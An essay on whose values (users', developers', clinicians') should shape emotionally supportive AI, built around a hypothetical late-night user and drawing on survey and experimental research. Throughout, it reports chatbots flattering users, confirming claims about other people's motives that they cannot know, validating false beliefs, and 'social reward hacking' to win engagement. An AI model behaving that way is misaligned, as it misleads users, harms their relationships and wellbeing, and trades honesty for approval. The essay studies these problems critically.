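# Whose values should guide an AI system's emotional support when users, designers and clinicians disagree

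## The choices an emotionally supportive AI has to make

Emotional support AI is any AI system that people use for comfort, company or help with feelings, whether or not anyone built it for that. Some come from mental health companies, but many are ordinary chatbots that a person may ask for a recipe in the afternoon and talk to about a breakup at night. Someone has to decide how these systems respond to distress. Users, the companies that build the systems, clinicians and lawmakers all have a stake in that decision, and they often want different responses to the same message. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not encourage suicide, but people disagree about how it should respond to more ordinary messages.

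In a hypothetical case, an adult named Mara writes to a general-purpose chatbot at one in the morning. Her sister has cancelled a visit for the second time, they quarrelled on the phone, and Mara is sure her sister cancelled to hurt her. She asks the chatbot to take her side and says she does not want to hear about therapy. She adds that the chatbot is the only one she talks to. Nothing in her message suggests danger, and the chatbot has only her account of what happened.

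The AI could agree: "You're right. She cancelled because you don't matter enough to her, and you have every reason to be furious." This reply is what Mara asked for, so it meets her momentary preference, meaning what a user wants from the reply now. That has some value, since her sister may have treated her badly. But the reply also presents the sister's motive as fact, when the only evidence is Mara's guess.

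A questioning reply would comfort Mara without endorsing her explanation: "Two cancellations in a row hurt, and it makes sense that you're still awake over it. I can't tell from here why she did it, though. Did she give a reason?" A clinician would plausibly favour this reply. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey, 97% of psychologists said that chatbots may reinforce harmful behaviours or delusional beliefs, according to EMARKETER's *Three-quarters of psychologists say patients discuss AI during therapy sessions*. Mara is certain about something she cannot know, though she is not delusional. By morning, she might prefer this reply too. It would then be her reflective preference, meaning what she would want on calm and informed reflection.

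Or the chatbot could refer her to other people: "I'm an AI, and I don't think I should be the only one you talk to. Is there a friend you could ring tomorrow? If these nights keep happening, a counsellor could help." A company has reasons to like this reply. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in autumn 2025, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged their son to take his own life. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) discusses that suit alongside other reported harms. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to notice when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, as Mara's last remark strongly suggests she does, and to encourage contact with real people and professional help.

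These pairings are approximate. A clinician who worries more about Mara's isolation than about her reasoning might refer her. A company that depends on subscriptions also has a reason to send her the reply that brings her back the next night.

### The choices that keep coming back

When a chatbot decides whether to validate or challenge a user, it makes two separate choices, one about the user's feelings and one about their account of what happened. For example, if a user says their sister hurt them, the chatbot can reply "It makes sense that you're hurt" without taking a position on what the sister did.

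An emotionally supportive AI also has to choose whether to keep talking or refer the user to someone else. There is little evidence that referral, which seems the more cautious option, has any effect. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 89.1% had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but the suggestion had no detectable association with contacting a professional. People whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. This is a single survey that relies on people's memories, and those already inclined to contact a friend may have prompted the chatbot to suggest it. Still, suggesting a friend and suggesting therapy look like quite different replies, and a rule to refer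 when in doubt would treat them as the same. The therapy suggestion may also be redundant, since 71.3% of the sample were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both.

Emotional reliance, meaning attachment to an AI system at the expense of other relationships, obligations or wellbeing, is harder to catch in any one reply because it can build up over months of conversations that each look harmless. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly a million people at the time, show signs of heightened emotional attachment. They describe the research on effects as mixed: some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots to more loneliness, others find less loneliness, and others find no measurable effect on emotional dependence. Mara's remark, "The only one I talk to", is ambiguous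 too, because she may have people around her whom she doesn't want to burden. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), while 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to.

The AI must also choose whether to remind Mara that she is talking to an AI. A widely used standard for chatbots, that they be helpful, honest and harmless, requires a system to reveal what it is when a user asks, and not to feign mental states. Mara has not asked and already knows, and an unprompted reminder at one in the morning could make her feel shut out.

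In a crisis, the AI has to choose whether to escalate, for example by showing a hotline number or connecting the user to a person. Varadarajan and colleagues had participants rank six possible responses to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and scored how far each person favoured resources or a handoff over continued engagement. The score was +1.30 among those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.07, or practically no preference, among those with two or more markers of risk. So the people escalation is meant for favoured it least. One in five of all participants said they had been afraid of what might happen if they told a professional.

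### How values get into a model

No one sits behind the screen weighing these choices when Mara presses enter. People made most of them earlier, in several places.

A company's written policy describes how its model should behave. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2024) observe that the principles developers use are often not transparent. These principles combine private decisions with policy guidelines, legal protocols and human rights documents.

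A document does nothing until training turns it into behaviour, and much of that happens through preference training, which adjusts a model towards replies that human raters or users score higher. In the common version, raters see two candidate replies to the same message and pick one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r, chosen so that the probability of a rater picking reply A over reply B is

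P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose 70 raters in 100 prefer the reply that agrees with Mara over the one that questions her. The fitted gap between the scores is then about 0.85 in favour of agreement, and further training pushes the chatbot towards such replies. The other 30 raters' choices make the gap smaller, but the scores don't record their reasons. In some versions, another AI model rates the replies using written principles. Gabriel and colleagues worry that human raters' preferences may end up governing how a model treats people quite unlike them, and that averaging favours the majority of raters. Raters comparing two replies as paid work are also in a very different state from Mara, who is awake and angry. When this process rewards more agreement than is warranted, the result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users.

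Training a model towards one value can also weaken another. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs. The tuned models still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks.

Companies can quickly change how their AI systems give emotional support. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to retrain ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care. Clinicians' values therefore influenced the model too, but at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 for the 15 August model to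 0.976 for the 3 October model, where higher means closer to what OpenAI wants. OpenAI wrote the test and warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. Still, a user in Mara's position could have met noticeably different behaviour seven weeks apart, under the same product name, without having chosen anything.

Safety classifiers are programs that estimate whether a message shows, for instance, acute distress, and trigger a different treatment if it does. In September 2025 OpenAI was testing a router that could move a sensitive conversation to another model, message by message. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router applied "regardless of which model a person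 first selected", which places the company's judgement about distress above the user's choice of model. Such a system needs a threshold, and setting it requires a value judgement about whether missed cases or false alarms are worse. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a research classifier that caught 87% of the conversations human reviewers had labelled as mental health related, but a third of the conversations it flagged were false alarms.

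The system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, and users usually do not see it. Even a prompt of two short sentences can change how the model responds. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used prompts of that length when they had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. When the prompt cast the model as a close friend, it agreed more with the poster's version of events and offered fewer alternative views than it did with no prompt. When the prompt cast it as a licensed therapist, both effects reversed. The shifts were modest, around a fifth of a standard deviation or less.

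Users make some of these choices themselves, through settings, saved instructions, a persona, or just a request like Mara's. Where they choose nothing, the AI uses a default that someone at the company chose.

### Which systems, and how many people

The same reply means different things in different products. Systems built for mental health are presented to users as such. Clinical psychologists and researchers designed Ebb, from the meditation company Headspace, around motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (2026) describes it as offering guidance below the level of clinical treatment, with built-in safety mechanisms. Someone who opens Ebb has some reason to expect a referral. Companion apps, some with tens of millions of users, are designed to engage people emotionally, often as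 a friend or partner, so discouraging attachment would work against the product's purpose. General assistants such as ChatGPT are offered as neither therapist nor friend. A user like Mara therefore has no agreed role to hold the chatbot to, and the dispute over whose values should guide it is least settled here.

The dispute also affects many people. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. They found that 13.1%, or about 5.4 million nationally, had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22.2% among 18-to-21-year-olds, though that figure rests on 147 respondents. Among all who had used it this way, 92.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. A follow-up by McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot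 Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that the overall share was 19.2% by November 2025, or about 8.2 million people. The follow-up question added "stressed" to the list of feelings, which may account for part of the rise. Of those users, 63.3% had told no one.

The most often repeated figure for adults comes from *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Stade, Tait and colleagues, 2026), which found that 24% of the US adults surveyed used general-purpose language models for their mental health, mainly because the models are free, convenient and available when needed. The sample probably contained too many early adopters of technology for 24% to be a reliable national figure. A conservative adjustment put the number at 13 to 17 million people, which is closer to one US adult in twenty than one in four.

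Counting conversations gives even smaller numbers. McBain, Zhang and colleagues found that 0.21% of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% contained any mental health content. Mara, who wants an ally against her sister, would probably fall outside the narrower count, so a safeguard that switches on only for "mental health conversations" may never switch on for her.

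### Misalignment among four parties

Researchers often describe alignment as a relation between one AI system and one person, or one group, whose wishes it should serve. Gabriel and colleagues argue that an assistant stands in a relation with four parties: the AI itself, the user, the developer and society. A system is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one at another's expense, and they list six ways this can happen:

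- the AI over the user, or over society;
- the developer over the user, or over society;
- the user over society;
- society over the user.

They deliberately leave out favouring the user over the developer. Strong privacy protections, for example, might cost a company money, but that is a commercial weakness rather than a moral fault. A system can also fail by harming someone without benefiting anyone.

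Each of the three replies to Mara can be faulted under this scheme. The agreeing reply favours the developer over the user if the company tuned its chatbot to agree because agreement keeps people subscribed. It may also favour the user over society, which includes people outside the conversation, such as the sister. The referring reply favours the developer if its main function is to protect the company from lawsuits. Gabriel and colleagues tentatively count an assistant as aligned with its user if its help benefits the user, was requested and takes the form the user expected. Mara asked for help, but she did not expect the questioning reply. The agreeing reply meets her expectation but may not benefit her.

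So each party can describe the reply it dislikes as misaligned. Whether it is right depends almost entirely on what "disproportionately" means, which Gabriel and colleagues leave to principles that a fair process of public deliberation would produce and that people would actually endorse. Their scheme also has no separate place for the clinician, who could claim authority either by representing society's standards of care or by defending Mara's wellbeing against her stated wishes. It treats the user as a single party too, although Mara may want a different reply when she writes at one in the morning than when she rereads the conversation at breakfast.

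## Following what the user wants

The simplest way to settle the dispute is to let Mara decide. She is an adult, it is her sister and her bad night, and she has said clearly what kind of reply she wants. But "what Mara wants" can mean at least three things, and the case for following users is much stronger for some than for others.

### Three things Mara might want

In the moment, she wants agreement and no talk of therapy. A company can observe this kind of preference directly through her request, her rating of the reply and whether she comes back the next day.

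Nobody can directly observe Mara's reflective preference, the one she would have if she were calm and informed, because she may never be both. By breakfast she may be calm, but she still won't know why her sister cancelled. If her sister had spent the evening in a hospital waiting room, Mara might be appalled to learn that a chatbot had called her sister uncaring. If her sister had gone to a party, Mara might wish the chatbot had been blunter.

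A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), with the example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Mara might have a mild version of this conflict when she types, "I know I do this. I always want someone to tell me I'm right, and I hate it." Unlike a reflective preference, this is an attitude she actually has at one in the morning. It can still be mistaken, since on reflection she might decide that she is too hard on herself and that there is nothing wrong with wanting an ally now and then.

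*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a way to write down something close to a reflective preference. Let τ be the course that events took, and θ_T the person's preferences at some later time T. The score is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T),

which is high when the person, looking back from T, would rather have had some other course that was readily available, and low when they stand by what happened. This has the practical advantage that someone could ask Mara at time T. But the answer depends on the choice of T, since Mara may feel differently at breakfast and a year later. And a later preference need not be an informed one.

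Preference training mostly picks up what people want in the moment. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the technique treats all feedback alike, whether a rating expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older psychological research to argue that people rarely have ready-made preferences in new situations and instead form them by reflecting. So when Mara gives a thumbs-up at one in the morning, she may not have a considered view for it to misrepresent. She may form one only when someone asks her to think about it.

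### The argument for user authority

The argument that users should decide how an AI supports them rests on four premises:

1. Users know their own situation best.
2. Users can tell whether support is good.
3. Users' preferences are their own.
4. The consequences fall mainly on users.

If all four hold, it is hard to see why anyone but Mara should choose the reply she gets. She would be likely to choose well because she knows her situation and recognises good support. She would also have a claim to choose, even if she chose badly, because the preference is hers and she bears the consequences. Showing that users make mistakes therefore isn't enough to defeat the argument.

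*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sets out a moral version of this argument before reporting on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It holds that people have to discover their own values, meaning lasting principles rather than shallow preferences in a single situation. An AI that replaces the user's value judgements with its own therefore risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. The paper cites the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who thought therapy should restore people's ability to sense and act on what matters to them. This argument supports respecting Mara's values, but it doesn't obviously support granting every request she makes.

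### What users know about their own situation

Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people who had used chatbots for mental health support for *The Typing Cure*, including at least one from every inhabited continent. All of them had first opened a chatbot for other reasons, either for help with programming or out of curiosity, and worked out their own uses later.

Those uses were specific to each person. Taylor, a woman in the US (all names are pseudonyms), sometimes wanted to "scream into the bot" and get nothing back. Ashwini found ChatGPT excellent when her ADHD left her unable to start a task, but useless when her autism left her dysregulated. The chatbot suggested that Umar, in Nigeria, see a therapist, but he said there weren't really any where he lived and that people there would first tell him to pray. Mina, a bisexual woman in South Korea, liked the chatbot's American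 slant because she expected it to be more accepting than her parents. A company writing one policy for both Umar and Mina would have had no way of knowing that the same cultural bias would help her but not him.

Song and colleagues use these interviews to introduce therapeutic alignment, which means aligning a chatbot with values that support the healing and broader wellbeing of someone in distress. They take these values from research on what different psychotherapies have in common, such as a trusting relationship with shared goals, acceptance without judgement, and an explanation of the distress that both sides believe. They found that the same behaviour could satisfy a value for one person and violate it for another. The chatbot's constant acceptance made some participants feel safe, while others found it fake. So they describe therapeutic alignment as something users and chatbots construct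 together, through prompts, personas and expectations. If that is right, nobody can fully judge a reply to Mara without knowing how Mara takes it.

Participants also worried that a chatbot trained to be endlessly positive could affirm harmful behaviour without their noticing. Qiao, who said her chatbot made her feel loved, was afraid of losing it. Firuza showed good judgement in making a rule that a long session with ChatGPT meant spending as much time with friends, but Song and colleagues also describe people going past sensible limits without realising it. The sample probably leans towards satisfied users, since much of the recruiting took place in forums for chatbot users and peer support. Song and colleagues recommend that later studies seek out people whom chatbots have harmed.

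A more basic difficulty is deciding where a person's "own situation" ends. Mara is the authority on how hurt she is, what she and her sister said on the phone, and what has helped her on nights like this, but she can't know directly why her sister cancelled. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked for exchanges that could leave a user with distorted beliefs about reality. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among the moderate and severe cases, the possible distortion was most often about what was going on in someone else's mind. The chatbot usually confirmed what the user already believed or sounded certain about something nobody could know; it seldom made things up. The agreeing reply to Mara does the same, so her knowledge gives her authority over much of the conversation, but not over the claim she wants the chatbot to confirm.

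### Recognising good support

People can know their own lives thoroughly and still misjudge a reply. Chi and colleagues found that short friend and therapist prompts changed how much GPT-5.6 agreed with people, and they also tested whether anyone would notice the change.

The model answered each of 2,991 Reddit posts three times, once with each of two personas and once with none. Two other AI models then checked every reply for nine behaviours and rated the strength of any they found. Both models successfully scored 8,930 replies. The nine behaviours fell statistically into three groups: soothing, reframing and endorsing. Endorsing covers agreeing with the user's account of causes, agreeing with their moral view of other people, and raising the emotional intensity.

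| Change compared with no persona, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist personas both comforted people more than the default did. Endorsing was almost uncorrelated with soothing (0.04), so a reply can be very comforting without agreeing with the user's story. People who were venting, as Mara is, got more endorsement than people who asked for advice, and the gap between friend and therapist was also wider for them.

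Chi and colleagues then showed 94 US adults one post each, with its three replies in random order, without saying who or what had written them. Two clinically trained raters also coded 60 of the replies. Both trained raters saw a particular endorsing behaviour in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters caught 18 of these, or 60%. Yet the lay raters found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, scoring the friend replies 2.87, the therapist replies 2.78 and the default replies 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 4.

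This is slightly odd evidence against users' competence. The raters' helpfulness scores hardly varied with endorsement, so the raters weren't falling for it and rewarding it. A company that tracked only those scores could make its chatbot noticeably more or less agreeable without seeing them change.

I would not rely heavily on the 60% figure, because it is based on only 30 instances and the plausible range is 42% to 75%.

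The two trained raters also agreed only moderately about endorsing, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.40, against 0.80 for soothing (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Some of what the lay raters "missed" may therefore reflect an unclear category. The lay raters were also judging replies to strangers, while Mara would be judging a reply about her own sister, which might make her sharper or, because she is angry, less careful. Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and collected no data on what happened to anyone afterwards, so their study is not evidence that endorsement hurt people. They also accept that endorsement can be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly.

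In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 US adults discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of the same model: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which version they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They seem to have wanted to feel understood and chosen the version that made them feel that way, without mistaking its affirmation for good advice.

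Sharma and colleagues similarly found that, in real use, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. They think this may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, though they allow that some people may have a robust wish to defer.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who did not know which model they had used showed no preference for more sycophancy than an ordinary model gave them. This is compatible with the 54.6%, because the neutral version in the experiment that produced that figure was probably less warm than most commercial chatbots, since a second step had removed its validating language. People may want a fair amount of affirmation and already be getting it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preference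 data and found that raters favoured validating replies only somewhat on average, and that the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, tried to work around it, and eventually stopped bringing emotional matters to AI.

Users can judge well whether they felt understood, but they are much worse at judging whether a reply has quietly taken their side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that users, when asked in general terms, name truthfulness as one of the things they most want from AI, but it warns that their choices in actual conversations may not match. Their general answers seem closer to reflective preferences, while their choices in conversation seem more momentary.

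### Preferences the chatbot helped to form

Suppose Mara has talked to the chatbot every night for months. Her wish to keep talking to it may partly be a product of those conversations. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that this undermines a standard assumption in alignment research, that people's goals exist before they meet the AI and stay fixed while it learns them. While the system is learning a person's goals, their relationship with it can change both what they want and how they rate what they get.

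They call aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for this mutual influence "socioaffective alignment". The corresponding failure is social reward hacking, in which a system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that bring it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without the company or the user intending it. The resulting conflicts are within Mara herself, between what she wants tonight and what would serve her later, between making up her own mind and absorbing the chatbot's influence, and between spending time with it and with other people.

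That was a theoretical argument. Some of the same researchers then ran a large trial, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, describe. They wanted to vary how hard a chatbot tries to build a relationship, as a pharmacologist varies a dose. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a direction among those numbers that corresponds to a trait. If h is the model's internal state and v the steering vector, the altered state is

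h + λv,

where λ sets the dose. At λ = +1 the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, disclosed things about itself and signalled that it was invested in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its setting, as they might have done with a written instruction.

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional and personal topics and others about politics. A separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

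In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased with relationship-seeking models. Users' sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with these models and rose faster over the month, even as their sense that the AI understood them declined. People who had used these models also had a stated intention to seek AI companionship that was about 6 points higher. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

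Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People assigned to discuss emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those assigned to discuss politics (0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues suspect that a missed benefit is a more likely explanation than direct harm, based on a comparison with the single-conversation group. That comparison is weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups.

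Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, and worry when the two no longer match. In this trial, 23.0% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. When emotional conversations were added, the estimate rose to one more person for every 11.

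The effects were only a few points on a 100-point scale, and the largest group, 45.2%, came to like and want the AI more at the same time, as people do with a new friend. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose (λ = 0.5), and the strongest dose put people off. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about λ = 0.28, not far below the peak. Because participants were randomly assigned to models, the trial does show that a supplier's design choice can change what users later say they want.

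That may not make the preference any less Mara's. Friends shape what we want too, and we don't usually think a wish to see a friend is alien because the friend's charm caused it. Frankfurt's account suggests a better test, which is whether Mara, on reflection, wants to be moved by her wish to keep talking. But the conversations could have shaped that attitude as well. In the trial, relationship-seeking models moved people's view of the AI by about 14 points away from "tool" and towards "friend". The philosopher Gary Watson raised the general problem in *Free Agency* (1975): second-order desires are still desires, so it is unclear why they should have any special authority in determining what the person really wants.

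Under a more demanding test, Mara's wish would count only if she would still endorse it after learning how it came about and who gained from it. Many attachments to chatbots might pass. A housebound person could know how the product steers users and makes money from subscriptions, and still be glad of the company. An attachment that brings less and less enjoyment and no measurable benefit would be less likely to pass, and it would fail by the user's own standards.

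### People outside the conversation

What the chatbot tells Mara about her sister may affect how Mara treats her. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI models take the user's side. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

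They then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined being the party at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. In the imagined disputes, endorsement made people surer that they were right, by 62% and 43%, and less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21%. In the live chat, these effects were 25% and 10%. A friendlier or more machine-like tone made no difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI.

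The same participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and those who received them were more inclined to return. Many called the endorsing models "objective" or "fair". These findings count against the ideas that users can tell good support from bad and that the consequences fall mainly on them.

These experiments, however, compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than agreement making them more stubborn. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral AI in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. They found that one conversation with an affirming AI neither increased the blame people put on the other party nor reduced their willingness to see that party's perspective. They measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues, so their finding narrows the earlier result but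 does not overturn it. The experiments on sycophantic advice show that agreement leaves people less ready to repair a relationship than criticism does. They provide little evidence about the questioning reply to Mara, which neither agrees nor criticises. They also measured only intentions, without following up to see who apologised.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found effects on relationships in a longer study, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI held 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the affirming version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers deliberately chose topics that involved possibly unwise decisions, so the effect, already small, might be smaller in ordinary use. Still,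 some of the harm would fall on friends and relatives who have started to seem like hard work to the user.

A defender of user authority can reply that all advice affects other people. If Mara rang a friend at one in the morning, her sister would have no veto over what the friend said. That seems right, so the sister's interests do not give anyone else control of the conversation. But they do mean that Mara's satisfaction cannot be the only measure of a good reply. A friend might take the sister into account because they know her or will have to face her at a birthday party. *Position* (2026) observes that training a model on the current user's satisfaction mostly misses effects on other people. Mara's sister never sees the reply, so she cannot rate it.

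### Whether reflective preferences rescue the argument

Much of the evidence against following momentary preferences relies on users' own standards. People say they want truthfulness. Participants in the steering trial lost enthusiasm for the models they had liked in the first session. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 instances of users sending partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many of these users regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". These problems can be recognized without appealing to a clinician's or a company's values. On this reading, when what Mara wants at one in the morning is bad for her, authority passes to her own reflective judgment rather than to someone else.

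That standard works only if users recognize their mistakes on reflection, and some don't. Sharma and colleagues also found roughly 50 instances of users who had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had validated, and who in some cases had ended relationships or confronted people over them. Most said they still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. The study could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. But a system that counted later endorsement as success would count these users as well served. Endorsement should therefore count only when the user's reflection is informed, which means someone has to supply the information.

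Someone also has to work out what Mara would want on reflection. If the company guesses, it is in practice deciding for her, and it could describe almost any reply as the one she would have chosen. Appealing to her reflective preference then becomes hard to distinguish from paternalism, which means acting against or without a person's wishes for that person's own good.

Asking Mara beforehand avoids some of the guesswork. On a quiet Sunday, she could save an instruction: "When I'm angry with someone, ask me what else might explain it before you take my side." If she later writes at one in the morning and tells the chatbot to ignore that, her second-order desire probably still supports the Sunday instruction. But she may have learned something since Sunday, and people sometimes make rules for themselves that are too strict. *Position* proposes that the user choose the AI's role, and that the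 AI may disagree if it gives reasons, after which the user can overrule it. For Mara, this would mean one reasoned objection and then, if she insists, the support she asked for. This protects her less than a binding rule would, but it lets her make the final decision in the moment.

A settings menu alone would probably not capture reflective preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their choice experiment that offering people different styles is unlikely to be enough, since most picked the affirming one. But participants chose after only three short exchanges with each version and weren't told about possible effects, so their choices probably reflected momentary preferences. The researchers leave open whether warnings or prompts to reflect would change the result. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests a guided conversation that helps people work out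 what they want from an AI. None of these studies tested whether preferences formed that way would hold when a person is angry.

Momentary preferences also carry some weight of their own, partly because people thinking calmly would often allow for them. Many would want to be allowed to vent, and Taylor's wish to scream into the bot does not look like an error. On reflection, Mara might well want the bot to comfort her, leave therapy out of it and not argue with her at that hour, but also not to tell her things about her sister that it can't know. Her momentary preference would then determine the tone, timing and subject, but it would not justify the bot in claiming that her sister cancelled because Mara doesn't matter to her. Even if Mara endorsed that claim after long reflection, her endorsement would not make it true, and her sister would still have to live with the result.

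## Acting for the user's wellbeing against the user's wishes

A friend of Mara's might set aside what she asked for and think only about which reply would be good for her. An AI company could try to do the same, but it would first need to know what makes a reply good for her. Philosophers give three main answers, which lead to different replies.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into three kinds. Most philosophers still use his division, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader one.

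Hedonists think wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. The agreeing reply does well on this measure at one in the morning, because it is pleasant to hear that you are right. But hedonists count pleasure over a whole life, and if the reply leads to a month of silence between the sisters, one pleasant night won't make up for it. To choose between the replies, a hedonist would have to predict how each would affect the user's life, which nobody can do well.

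Desire theorists think wellbeing consists in getting what you want. If only present desires count, Mara should get the agreement she asked for. Parfit objected by imagining a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Someone who took it daily would satisfy many desires and gain nothing. The same objection applies to a chatbot that makes people want to come back. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to those a person would have if fully informed. Mara's wish to stay close to her sister would then probably matter more than her wish for an ally tonight, which favours the questioning reply.

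On a desire theory, as Roger Crisp points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, something benefits a person only by satisfying a desire that she actually has. This makes it hard to use the informed version to justify giving Mara her reflective preference in place of her momentary one. If she would welcome a question after a night's sleep but doesn't want one now, asking it benefits her only if it serves something else she already wants. Anyone who says it benefits her regardless is relying on the third kind of theory.

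Objective list theory holds that some things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. By this standard, the agreeing reply does badly because it encourages a belief Mara has no good grounds for and may damage her relationship with her sister. The referring reply could do best of the three if it led her to ring a friend. But many lists also include autonomy, meaning running one's own life, so a company that decides for Mara would take away one good while trying to add another.

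A company can therefore defend any of the three replies as serving her wellbeing. Settling on a theory of wellbeing would not give it permission to act against her wishes. As Crisp notes in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone could believe that certain things are good for people who don't want them and still think nobody may impose them.

### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may interfere with an adult's liberty except to prevent harm to others. Gerald Dworkin starts from this principle in *Paternalism* (1972) and identifies two arguments for it in Mill. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good, which supports a presumption against it but not a ban. The second is that free choice has absolute value, but even this argument allows some paternalism. Mill, for example, would not let people sell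 themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up.

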